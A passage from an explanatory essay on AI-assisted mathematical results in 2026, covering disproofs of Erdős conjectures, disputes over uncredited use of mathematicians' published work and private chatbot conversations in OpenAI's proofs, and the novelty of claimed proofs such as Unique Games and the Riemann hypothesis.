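pairs for infinitely many $n$. Erdős's stronger conjecture allowed only a constant in place of $\log\log\log n$, so this refutes it, but very slowly. The triple logarithm reaches 3 only when $n$ has about 230 million digits. The exponent still approaches 1, so the weaker form of the conjecture survives.

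The construction also uses a Golod–Shafarevich tower, but it gets its pairs differently. It uses number systems in which some versions of the numbers are real and others are not. In such a system, $u^2+v^2=1$ can have infinitely many solutions, and each solution gives a move of length exactly 1 without any choice of primes. But the solutions may be large in the non-real versions, so the block of points has to widen as the degree grows. This extra width prevents the exponent from staying above 1 by a fixed amount.

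Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who announced the Jacobian counterexample, also has a one-page disproof of the stronger conjecture. Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, lists a formal version. It proves that for every constant $C$ there are arbitrarily large sets of $n$ points with more than $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$ pairs at unit distance. This is again a smaller gain than a fixed increase in the exponent.

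Several methods therefore improve on Erdős's grid, and increasing the degree matters in both OpenAI's proof and Anthropic's longer one. This supports Gowers's view that the hints were short. It also makes the combination that OpenAI's model found look less inevitable, because OpenAI's proof gave the fixed gain and Anthropic's published proof did not.

### What people built on it

Mathematicians quickly improved the proof. Sawin noticed that a single split prime was enough, and Victor Wang suggested a simpler kind of tower. Lee, Pohoata and Zhu (2026), in *The Minkowski Grid Has Robustly Many Repeated Distances*, removed the classes of ideals from the argument. For a fixed positive $\delta$, they constructed sets of $n$ points in which every subset of at least $n^{1/2-\delta}$ points repeats some distance and every subset of at least $n^{1-\delta}$ points contains an isosceles triangle. The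 second property confirms a conjecture Erdős made in 1980. Lee had first obtained a version of the repeated-distance result with ChatGPT, working independently of Pohoata and Zhu.

The underlying idea, which they call "vertical amplification", is to take a construction in the whole numbers that gives only a slight gain and repeat it in systems of growing degree until the gain becomes a fixed power. Lenstra and others had used the same towers for other purposes, but the idea now works as a general method in this part of combinatorics. Combining known ideas can therefore add something to mathematics that those ideas did not offer separately, and describing the result as "only recombination" tends to obscure this.

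The best-known application is to the sum-product conjecture, another of Erdős's problems. Under this conjecture, any large set $A$ of numbers has close to $|A|^2$ different sums of two members, close to $|A|^2$ different products of two members, or both. For example, the set $\{1, 2, \dots, N\}$ has only $2N-1$ sums but a great many products, while the powers of two from 1 to $2^{N-1}$ have only $2N-1$ products but $N(N+1)/2$ sums.

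Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026) disproved the conjecture for real numbers in *The Sum-Product Conjecture Is False for Real Numbers*. They started from an example by Antal Balog and Trevor Wooley, which multiplies a short list of powers by a range of whole numbers. In that example, the numbers of distinct sums and products are both below the square of the set's size, but only by a logarithmic factor. Bloom and colleagues worked in a number system of high degree and replaced the powers with units, which are numbers whose reciprocals also belong to the system. They limited the size of the units in every version and multiplied them by a block $P$ of ordinary members.

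Products of two units are again units of limited size, so many of them coincide and the set has fewer products. Every sum stays within a slightly larger block, so there are few sums as well. In degree $d$, the number of products is at most $2^{-d}|A|^2$. Since the size of $A$ also grows only exponentially with $d$, this bound is smaller than $|A|^2$ by a fixed power of $|A|$. The improvement is tiny, with the exponent falling from 2 to about $2 - 0.00000087$. The conjecture for whole numbers remains open.

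People supplied almost all of this proof. Bloom and colleagues say the unit distance result inspired them to try number systems of large degree. They used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board, and it contributed a short argument that replaced a more complicated theorem. Bloom told New Scientist that he had already thought about the problem quite a bit, and that people try harder once they know something might be possible. Experts who had the right hint disproved a second famous conjecture with less number theory than the first disproof needed. That is probably the best support for Wood's claim about what an assembled team could have done.

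Anthropic's *An unconditional chain, not asserted* describes an AI solver that also reached much the same counterexample, after receiving the sum-product problem without hints or access to earlier work on it. The solver multiplied small units by carefully chosen members of the same kind of number system. It found and repaired two errors in its argument, and its checks turned up no others. It still declined to claim a disproof, because the conclusion contradicted expert opinion and it judged an undetected mistake much more likely.

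Anthropic does not say when the solver's training ended, so the solver may have learned from the unit distance disproof that such towers are useful. But it had assembled the decisive ideas and lacked only confidence that the experts were wrong. Its caution was reasonable, since most apparent disproofs of famous conjectures contain mistakes. Being told that the conjecture was false might have been enough for it to claim the theorem.

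## Undisclosed training data and disputes over whose ideas were used

Anthropic has not disclosed its solver's training data, which is not unusual. Outsiders rarely know what a commercial model was trained on, so they struggle to tell whether it derived an idea independently or learned it from someone else's work. In August and September 2026, three mathematicians publicly asked whether OpenAI's results had drawn on their work.

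### Mossel's argument

The mathematician Elchanan Mossel argues that, without more disclosure, nobody can determine scientifically whether language models reason from what they have read to new knowledge or reproduce people's work without credit. In science, the latter is plagiarism. The same lemma could be evidence for either, depending on whether the training data contains a near-duplicate, and companies keep that data private.

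Mossel appeals to Karl Popper's principle that a scientific claim must be refutable, meaning that some possible observation would show it to be false. He thinks a claim of machine reasoning fails this test unless the developer publishes four things:

- the code that trained the model;
- the full training data, in searchable form;
- the model itself, including its parameters;
- the complete log of prompts and responses.

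The training data would show whether the result was available to the model, and the conversation log would show how much the user contributed. A log of one conversation may not be enough, because many chatbots carry summaries from one chat to the next. The code and the model would let others repeat the experiment, which is otherwise hard when companies keep updating their models. Mossel considers the training data most important and names IBM's Granite models as a notable exception to the usual secrecy.

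He also describes how a model's output can mislead people even when it contains no claim of discovery. The user reads in the output that a search found no earlier source, and then announces the result as new.

Popper's principle is less of an obstacle than Mossel suggests, because anyone with the right old paper can refute a claim that a result is new, as happened within hours to the proof of Erdős problem 333. Mossel's objection is stronger against the further claim that the model reasoned its way to the result, because an old paper shows only that the answer was available. Even full disclosure of the training data might not settle whether the model reasoned. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Subbarao Kambhampati's lab at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct reasoning steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones. The model did no worse on a formal reasoning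 task, so written steps may be poor evidence of how a model reaches its answer.

A result can also be new even if it doesn't credit its sources. If a model combines two published lemmas in a way nobody had thought of and cites neither, that is bad scholarship, but the result is still new. First Proof's Möbius-band solutions borrowed heavily from an existing proof without credit, but adapted it to a new setting.

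Other people's work can influence an AI proof in at least three ways. The model may have trained on published work, or on private drafts that someone entered into a chatbot. Or the people running the model may have heard that a problem had been solved. Such a rumour contains no mathematics, but it can help them decide where to use computing power.

### Published work behind the Astra results

In early August 2026, OpenAI released ten results from an internal version of Astra, its next major model. People used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The original announcement said there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade.

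One of the results concerns how densely equal balls can fill space in very high dimensions. A theorem of Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies uses a suitable function to give an upper bound on this density. Suppose $f$ depends only on distance from the origin, and its Fourier transform $\hat f$, which describes $f$ as a mixture of waves, is never negative. If $f(0)=\hat f(0)=1$ and $f(x)\le 0$ whenever $|x|\ge r$, then no packing fills a larger share of space than the volume of a ball of radius $r/2$. In one dimension, the tent-shaped function $f(x)=\max(0,\,1-|x|)$ works with $r=1$ and gives a bound of 1, which is the best possible because intervals can fill a line completely. Functions that give good bounds are much harder to find in high dimensions.

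Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University objected on 3 August. In *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, Miller (2026) wrote that OpenAI had presented the use of the Mellin transform on these functions as its first innovation, although a 2016 paper had already used it prominently and was the first result in a web search for the obvious terms. Miller co-authored that paper, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. He was sure that OpenAI had trained on the 2016 paper and asked what else could explain the similarity between the passages.

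Independent rediscovery is one possible explanation. The Mellin transform of $f$ is

$$\int_0^\infty f(r)\,r^{s-1}\,dr,$$

a standard tool for studying how functions behave under stretching, so a capable solver might try it without having read the paper. The shared transform is therefore weaker evidence of copying than the reused labels in the Möbius-band problem. But the paper had been public for a decade and was very probably in the training data, so a model would have had little need to rediscover the idea.

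Accounts differ on whether OpenAI cited the paper. flyingpenguin's *ThanksNOTgiving*, a personal blog post, says OpenAI's main paper cites it once, for a preliminary step. Miller seems to be describing a separate document in which OpenAI explains how the ideas came together, so both may be right. OpenAI told Scientific American that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to its paper. On 16 August Miller added that he had still received no reply.

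Miller says he is deeply impressed by the main achievement, which improves a long-standing upper bound, so his complaint does not imply that the whole result was copied.

Another of the ten results showed that a non-sofic group exists. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone. It is sofic if permutations of a finite set can imitate any finite part of its multiplication table as accurately as one likes (Rényi Institute, 2026). Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic.

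The key step combines ideas from a 2016 paper by Gábor Kun on expanders, which are sparse networks that are hard to cut apart, and a 2019 paper by Kun and Andreas Thom that contains a theorem called centralizer rigidity. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was stunned by the result at first but found it less novel once he had studied it as he would a human proof. He thinks OpenAI's mathematicians did their best in the paper to credit the earlier work, and he blames the company's publicity for the claim that there had been no progress.

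Thom (2026), in *On the existence of non-sofic groups*, describes the step as a really clever use of his theorem, but with a short proof that needs no new techniques. He had always hoped the theory would have significant applications but had not found the right setting for one. This is unusually good evidence of what the model added, because if a coauthor of the theorem missed this use while looking for one, the 2019 paper cannot have made it obvious. The key step was a recombination of published results that apparently had not been put together in print before.

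Thom wrote to Mark Sellke and Sébastien Bubeck at OpenAI that it was intellectually dishonest to rely on a 2019 paper while announcing that there had been no progress for a decade. Sellke largely agreed, and OpenAI changed the announcement.

### Thom's private conversations

Thom and a colleague in Dresden had spent months discussing these techniques and possible extensions with ChatGPT. In the same email, he asked whether those conversations had been part of the training data, or accessible to the model while it worked on the proof. Sellke's complete answer was "Regarding your conversations with ChatGPT: that did not happen."

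Thom did not pursue the matter until 8 September, when OpenAI gave a more guarded answer to similar questions from other mathematicians. It said it had accessed no specific user data but could not rule out that de-identified data had helped to improve its models. Read literally, Sellke's sentence means that the conversations played no part. Thom said he could no longer tell whether Sellke was denying training on the conversations or only direct access to them, and on 11 September he called the answer "materially misleading". Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reported on 10 September that OpenAI had not publicly addressed Thom's posts.

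Thom does not claim to have proof, and he accepts that the model could have learned the techniques from his published papers. He is suspicious because the model took an approach he had been discussing at length with ChatGPT, even though other approaches, related to quantum games, had seemed more promising at the time.

But the choice of route is weak evidence. If training on the conversations would have made the model twice as likely to take this route, then seeing it take the route doubles the odds that it had trained on them, for example from 1:20 to 1:10. There is also a selection effect, because many mathematicians discuss their work with chatbots. Whichever method had succeeded, one of its inventors might well have had reason to ask the same question.

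By Thom's account, he had not found the decisive use of his theorem, so he could not have typed it into ChatGPT. His conversations might still have given a model a useful hint by making it more likely to try the theorem.

Thom had disabled model training in his settings on 29 June. He points out that users can't check whether a company honours that setting, and that it doesn't affect earlier conversations or material already selected from them. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, OpenAI does not train on enterprise customers' conversations by default, while people with personal accounts have to opt out. Thom wants the company to disclose the relevant settings, datasets and model versions, and to explain what it means by de-identified data.

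Published and private work are sometimes hard to tell apart. A user of the mathematics forum Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026), quotes an author whose unfinished draft went online in January 2025 without his knowledge. The author understands that AI models began using it 18 months later. He gives no evidence for this in the quoted statement, but anyone collecting training data could easily find a draft on an open web page.

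### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The guarded answer of 8 September concerned the Navier–Stokes problem, where all three ways of passing on an idea came into dispute. For a fluid with velocity $u$ and pressure $p$, the equations are

$$\partial_t u + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0.$$

Here $\nu$ is the viscosity, or internal friction, and $f$ is an external force. Setting $\nu=0$ gives the Euler equations. The problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up.

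A force $f$ gives the solver extra freedom, because one can choose a flow that blows up, put it into the equation and define $f$ as whatever makes the two sides agree. The hard part is choosing the flow so that the large terms cancel and $f$ stays smooth. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed this approach over several years.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic extended it with a great deal of help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) summarises Buckmaster's statement that they had worked for almost a year before a breakthrough on 15 August. Their main result was a blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force. According to the anonymous essay *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), they also believed they had a blow-up result for a version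 of Navier–Stokes with weakened viscosity, but had not finished checking it in Lean.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's side. On 1 September, its researchers heard rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. They then set an internal model to work on every open Millennium problem and some easier ones. Nearly 100 agents running the model worked for about 50 hours and found a blow-up for the Euler equations without a force. OpenAI gave this result to other agents and moved more of its computing to Navier–Stokes. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the start, some 10,000 agents found a Navier–Stokes blow-up with a smooth force.

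Buckmaster announced the Euler result on the evening of 7 September, and OpenAI announced its proof the next day. He had asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on, or had access to, the Codex sessions containing all the drafts for the project. OpenAI told him that the model had not looked up user data, but did not answer his question about training. "I am not accusing anyone of anything," he wrote, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*.

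OpenAI's statements about user data in the two disputes differ in strength and scope:

| Date in 2026 | Whose data | OpenAI's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Early August | Thom's ChatGPT conversations | "That did not happen" |
| 8 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge's use of OpenAI products | OpenAI accessed no specific user data, but could not rule out that de-identified data helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely |
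| 9 September | Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the previous two months | They could not possibly have influenced the system, including through training |

The last statement is the strongest, and it covers the breakthrough of 15 August. But the project had lasted almost a year, so the statement leaves out most of the earlier drafts. It also omits Alpöge's prompts. It may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it.

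Published work is enough to explain why the two projects used similar methods. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) says that OpenAI's proof follows a strategy closely related to one suggested by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose papers OpenAI cites. Buckmaster also traces his own approach to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal for the work. One version of the official problem is to prove breakdown with a smooth force, which also suggests the method.

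The similarity of the two proofs is disputed. Live Science reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the approaches appeared to be different, and that Buckmaster disputes this. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. Bubeck said that OpenAI had solved the Euler problem by totally different means and had not used the pair's prompts or proofs to prompt its models.

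OpenAI acknowledges that a rumour prompted the project, although the rumour seems to have been exaggerated. OpenAI believed that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved Navier–Stokes, and learned only later that their result was for the forced Euler equations. The rumour carried little mathematical information, since six Millennium problems were open and even knowing the right two would have narrowed 15 possible pairs to one, which is about 4 bits. Its main effect was probably to encourage more effort. OpenAI put the cost of the solution in the millions of dollars, and people are more willing to spend that much if they think a solution is within reach.

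Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI had also learned which method the pair were using, which would have been a much better hint than the rumour. OpenAI says it gave some groups of agents the versions of the problem that call for a proof and other groups the versions that call for a counterexample, so the agents did not start with the answer. But its researchers collected useful ideas from the groups and passed them on. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem. Readers could use a complete log, which Mossel recommends, to check whether any prompt mentioned the method, but not what the model had learned in training.

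### Experiments that could settle such disputes

Searching the training data is the most direct test. AlphaGeometry's developers could do this because they had generated all of its training examples. An auditor with access to OpenAI's data could look for Thom's conversations by account and date, which should be easier than recognising a theorem in unfamiliar notation. The search would also have to cover training examples derived from conversations, since these could contain Thom's ideas without his name. Finding the conversations would show that the model could have learned from them, but not that it needed them.

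To test whether a model needed the Kun–Thom paper, researchers could train one model on texts up to 2018 and another on texts up to 2019, then ask both for a non-sofic group. If the earlier model succeeded, the paper was not necessary. If only the later model succeeded, the paper might have been necessary, but other texts from 2019 could have helped instead. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark does not test this, because its 2022 cutoff applied only to the papers that models could consult, not to their training data.

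Removing a single result from the training data would isolate its effect better. For the sphere-packing proof, researchers could delete the 2016 paper and every passage that restates its idea, retrain the model and see whether it still found the Mellin transform. A second model, trained without an unrelated paper of similar length, would serve as a control. Finding every restatement would be hard, and retraining a leading model is extremely expensive.

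Adding a document to a model's training data would take less computation than removing one. Researchers could take a model whose training ended before a paper appeared, then train one copy on that paper and another on an unrelated one. Suppose the first copy solved a related problem in 30 of 100 attempts and the second in 8. The gap of 22 percentage points would be about four times its standard error, so chance would be a poor explanation. The experiment would still not show what happened inside a different model that had already been trained.

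Mossel suggests comparing how well models do on older and newer results. A lower score on newer results might only mean that they are harder, so the comparison needs a second model with a later training cutoff. In an invented example, both models try theorems first published in 2024 and 2025:

| Model | Theorems from 2024 | Theorems from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training ended in December 2024 | 60% | 45% |
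| Training ended in December 2025 | 65% | 63% |

The older model's score falls by 15 points and the newer model's by 2. If the difference in difficulty affects both models equally, about 13 points of the older model's drop come from not having seen the 2025 results. Such an experiment could show how much models rely in general on having seen results before, but it could not settle a dispute about one proof. First Proof provides problems that no model could have seen solved, but it has no matching set of older problems to compare them with.

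### What a proof's content rules out

Outsiders can sometimes rule out copying without seeing the training data, as with FunSearch's record cap set and the disproof of the unit distance conjecture. In both cases, the model could have learned useful methods from people, but almost certainly not the result itself.

Models' performance on altered problems gives similar evidence. Mossel cites a study in which models' scores collapsed when researchers changed names or numbers in elementary word problems, and he takes this as a sign of approximate retrieval. But the systems in First Proof's second batch handled the newly defined object in problem 7, so retrieval is a poor general explanation for what current systems do.

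The same reasoning applies to private drafts. Buckmaster and Alpöge had a blow-up for the Euler equations with a force, while OpenAI's agents found one without a force. An unforced blow-up is the special case $f=0$, but a solution that depends on a force does not provide one. So even if OpenAI's model had trained on every draft of the announced result, it could not have copied its Euler solution from them.

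For Navier–Stokes the comparison is less decisive. Both projects used a force, and the pair believed they had a result with weakened viscosity, so their drafts could have supplied much of the strategy. But weakening the viscosity makes blow-up easier, because viscosity tends to smooth out the flow. As far as the public accounts show, the drafts contained no argument that worked at full viscosity, so OpenAI's system had to find one.

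## New constructions and new theory: the results of autumn 2026

In August 2026, a common view was that AI could produce mathematical arguments found in no earlier paper or draft, but only from familiar ideas. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, divides the results up to then into counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove and applications of known techniques where experts had not thought of using them. It argues that no AI had yet developed "a substantial new conceptual framework" to solve a problem, but guesses that this will change sooner rather than later.

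That claim is about theory, so a new object is not enough to refute it. The 512-point cap set was new, but it did not change the concepts of its subject. A new method contributes more, because people can use it on other problems. A theory supplies definitions and general theorems that change how people think about a whole subject, as group theory did for polynomial equations. Since August, AI systems have produced strong candidates for new objects and some for new methods, but much less that looks like a new theory.

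### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August. By 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts. Liu counts these as 372 families of results from about 4,000 attempted problems, which means the model solved or advanced roughly 9% of what it tried. About half of the results were unverified at release, and within days OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised fourteen. Liu adds that a checking program found mistakes in eleven preprints, all of which kept their main conclusions after revision.

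Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, they took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking on average. People chose the problems, but a single prompt leaves much less room for a user to supply the decisive idea than months of conversation do. Hidden help is more likely to have come from the literature, because a model trained this late could have learned from papers posted as recently as the summer.

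Aaronson reports general agreement that the results range in quality from work worthy of a Fields Medal to claims that are wrong. Judging by the examples he picks out, they also seem to vary in novelty. Many of his colleagues had been closing in on a proof that a certain kind of shallow quantum circuit cannot determine whether a string has an odd number of ones, so the model may have finished work that people had nearly completed. By contrast, the answer to a question that he and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007 was the opposite of what most specialists expected.

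The matrix multiplication algorithm is a candidate for a new method. It multiplies two $n$ by $n$ matrices in about $n^{9/4}$ steps, compared with about $n^{2.373}$ after decades of refining the earlier approach. Aaronson writes that the new approach is completely different. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, reports that OpenAI followed the algorithm on 24 November with a proof that the optimal exponent is exactly 9/4.

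### The Unique Games proof

The code in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is the best candidate in the release for a new construction. Subhash Khot posed the conjecture in 2002. It concerns puzzles with many unknowns, each of which takes one of $k$ values. Every clue links two unknowns so that the value of either one determines the value of the other. Suppose $k=3$, the values are 0, 1 and 2, and adding 1 to 2 gives 0. The clues

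$$x_2 = x_1+1,\qquad x_3=x_2+1,\qquad x_1=x_3+1$$

all hold for $x_1=0$, $x_2=1$ and $x_3=2$. If the last clue is $x_1=x_3$ instead, at most two of the three can hold.

When all the clues can hold at once, a solution is easy to find by guessing the value of one unknown, working out the others from the clues, and trying another guess if they clash. The conjecture is that a few bad clues make the task hard, in the sense that for any small percentage, say 1%, there is a $k$ for which it is NP-hard to tell puzzles where 99% of the clues can hold together from puzzles where at most 1% can. An efficient method for an NP-hard problem would give efficient methods for thousands of other problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

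An algorithm from the 1990s splits the points of a network into two groups and guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum possible number of links between them. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard, and it implies similar limits for a range of other optimization problems.

Proofs in this area often write each of the $k$ values as a long string of bits, using a code that a quick random test can recognise. In the long code, the string for value $i$ records the $i$th bit of every list of $k$ bits. For $k=2$ the lists are 00, 01, 10 and 11, so value 1 becomes 0011 and value 2 becomes 0101. The string has $2^k$ bits, which is over a million when $k=20$. The short code keeps only some of these bits.

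A noise test picks one of the lists, flips each of its bits with a small probability, and compares the string's entries for the original and altered lists. If the probability is 1%, the entries of a codeword agree 99% of the time, because each entry depends on a single bit of its list. If the string instead recorded whether each list of 20 bits had an odd number of ones, the entries would agree only about 83% of the time.

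According to Dana Moshkovitz's messages in Aaronson's post, the Unique Games proof also has a noise test, but its code is "some crazy recursive construction" unlike either of these two. The code therefore seems to be a new object in a familiar kind of proof. It fits the definition of a new construction better than the unit distance disproof does, since specialists could name a source for nearly every part of the disproof. But the recursive code may still be built from known codes.

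Moshkovitz also complained that the paper relies on earlier work without discussing why that work applies despite known impossibility results. The Lean certificate is good evidence that the proof gets around these obstacles, but it does not identify the idea responsible, which could matter more than the code. Moshkovitz had to ask OpenAI's model Astra what the noise test achieves, and Astra pieced the answer together from claims scattered through the text.

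Human specialists had been making progress too. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed to publish a milestone when they heard rumours of an AI proof. Moshkovitz still thinks there may be a proof that uses the half-space code, which she considers natural. Such a proof would show that the model's strange code was unnecessary, but the code would still be new.

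### The permanent and the determinant

On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of another central conjecture in the theory of computation. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) calls it an algebraic analogue of P≠NP. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. If the rows are $(a,b)$ and $(c,d)$, the determinant is $ad-bc$ and the permanent is $ad+bc$. For larger grids, both add up the same products and differ only in the signs. A computer can find the determinant of an $n$ by $n$ grid in about $n^3$ steps, but the best known methods for the permanent take about $2^n$.

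Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications computes the permanent of an $n \times n$ matrix. Anthropic proved that any circuit of additions and multiplications that computes it needs at least $e^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$ operations for some constant $c>0$, and OpenAI proved the same with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Since $n^k = e^{k\log n}$, both bounds eventually exceed every polynomial. The proofs do not cover number systems in which $1+1=0$, where addition and subtraction are the same and the permanent equals the determinant.

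Two companies released proofs on the same day, which suggests that any leading system could have proved the conjecture by then, perhaps because the models had learned from the same recent papers. The different exponents suggest that the arguments are not identical. But release dates are weak evidence of when each model found its proof, and the coincidence does not show whether either argument contains an idea new to mathematics.

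### Stepanov's method and the Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows in more detail where the ideas came from. The zeta function is the sum of $1/n^s$ over all positive whole numbers $n$, extended to complex values of $s$. The hypothesis is that all its zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, have real part $\tfrac12$.

This is equivalent to a statement about primes. Each power of a prime $p$ up to $x$ contributes $\log p$ to a total. For $x = 10$, the prime powers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and the total is $3\log 2+2\log 3+\log 5+\log 7 = \log 2520$, or about 7.83. The hypothesis holds exactly when the total always stays within about $\sqrt{x}$ of $x$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Aaronson notes that AI had proved before November that no zero lies more than 3/8 from the line where the real part is $\tfrac12$. The trivial limit on this distance is $\tfrac12$.

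Levent Alpöge writes that the proof he found with Claude descends from an argument by Sergei Stepanov. In the late 1960s, Stepanov gave an elementary proof of a related theorem about how many solutions an equation has in a finite number system. To bound the number of solutions $N$, he built a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and zero many times over, as $(x-2)^3$ is zero three times over at 2. This count is called the multiplicity. A polynomial of degree $D$ has at most $D$ zeros counted with multiplicity, so if each solution has multiplicity at least $M$, then $MN \le D$ and

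$$N \le \frac{D}{M}.$$

In a system with $q$ elements, the bound exceeds the expected number by roughly $M + q/M$, apart from constants. If $q$ is 10,000, this is 1,010 when $M=10$ and 200 when $M=100$. The best choice of $M$ is about $\sqrt q$, which gives an error of the same size as the one in the Riemann hypothesis.

Differentiating a polynomial shows whether it has a zero repeated many times (a zero of high multiplicity), but whole numbers have no obvious derivative. The new proof imitates multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift is an established operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. Each lift in the chain substitutes for some extra multiplicity.

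Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting that, for a sum over primes up to $X$, the chain should contain about $\sqrt X$ lifts, or about a thousand when $X$ is one million. He thinks this detail alone would astonish mathematicians, but also remarks that the length could hardly have been anything else. Once someone has decided to chain lifts together, Stepanov's calculation suggests a length of about $\sqrt X$, so the hint is short in Gowers's sense. But few people would choose to start on a construction that keeps growing with the problem. The unit distance disproof needed a similar step, in which the model let the degree of its number systems increase without limit.

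*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps. The estimate is an upper bound for a combination of prime sums on intervals from $Y$ to $Y^{3/2}$, for arbitrarily large $Y$. The first of the other steps uses the Mellin transform to show that any zero to the right of the critical line would violate this bound. The second uses the symmetry of the zeros about the line to rule out zeros to the left. Any new method is therefore most likely to be in the estimate, where the chains of lifts occur.

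### Alpöge's part and Claude's

By his own account, Alpöge had meant to work on the Riemann hypothesis since he was a student. He planned to combine two quite different ideas, one of which was already new, that appear together in a simplified version of the problem. He guided the work to a setting where the same combination might succeed. He had also recognised an argument published by OpenAI as Stepanov's method without the multiplicity. His timeline begins on 6 October, the day of OpenAI's major release, so a rival company's model may have supplied one of the hints.

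He writes that Claude far outpaced him near the end. The later stages use functions with large groups of symmetries, a subject he has not mastered, and for some of those stages he could only paraphrase a machine-written summary. Claude also compiled the timeline.

Humans thus directed the work much more here than in the October release. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine report that also contrasts OpenAI's single prompts with months of repeated, expert-guided work using Claude. A less expert user might never have steered Claude to the right setting, and Alpöge gives no reason to think he would have found the later steps alone.

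Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, which is a reason to be cautious about his praise. But he also lists the steps he supplied and admits what he does not understand, which makes his account more credible. Someone with the full conversations could check whether Claude proposed the length of the chain unprompted or whether an earlier remark by Alpöge had pointed to it.

The choice of problem also makes this result better evidence than most. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that earlier successes might have come from famous problems that happened to be easy for AI. That explanation is much weaker here because people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a test in advance, though the problem may still have been easier than its reputation suggested.

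### What the Riemann proof takes from the literature

A formal proof lets readers list the earlier results a machine relied on. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, links to a 265-page working guide, written with Claude, Codex and Gemini, that includes a census of the published results used in the Lean code. Such a census shows which parts of the proof came from people's published work. The remaining parts, and the way all the parts fit together, may be new.

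A large share of the argument clearly comes from earlier work. Torres's summary also cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who thinks the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. It is therefore far from meeting Sarnak's AlphaZero Test, which would require a prover to start without any outside theory. But a human proof would have relied on the same literature, so this dependence does not distinguish Claude from a person.

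Rubinstein's guide also indicates how much people still had to understand in late November. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical language and proves none of them outright. The Lean proof has no such gaps, and Rubinstein ran the machine checks on it and found no errors.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original 17 million. Six kernels accepted it. A version meant to be easier to read has about 300,000 lines. The length of the original proof was therefore a very poor guide to the number of ideas in it.

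On this evidence, the chain of lifts looks like a new method made largely from known parts. It also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis for a family of functions related to zeta, so it is more than a trick for one case. To become a theory, it would need general definitions and theorems about such chains that other mathematicians could use.

### Complex structures on the six-dimensional sphere

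Heinz Hopf asked in 1947 whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, meaning a way to describe every small patch of it with complex coordinates that fit together smoothly. The two-dimensional sphere has one. Liu reports that on 23 August an internal version of Claude, directed by Alpöge, constructed a family of complex structures on the six-dimensional sphere in a 108-page manuscript, and that Boris Alexeev formalized the proof in Lean. People supplied both the question and the definition of a complex structure, so the novelty lies in the structures Claude constructed and perhaps in how it built them.

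### How models reprove Euclid

An AI proof can also look unfamiliar because models write proofs differently from people, even when the idea is old. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked models to reprove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. Claude Opus 4.6 did this three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. For each proposition, a fresh copy of the model could cite only the definitions, the basic assumptions and the earlier propositions. The researchers then compared the models' citations with those in Thomas Heath's English translation of Euclid.

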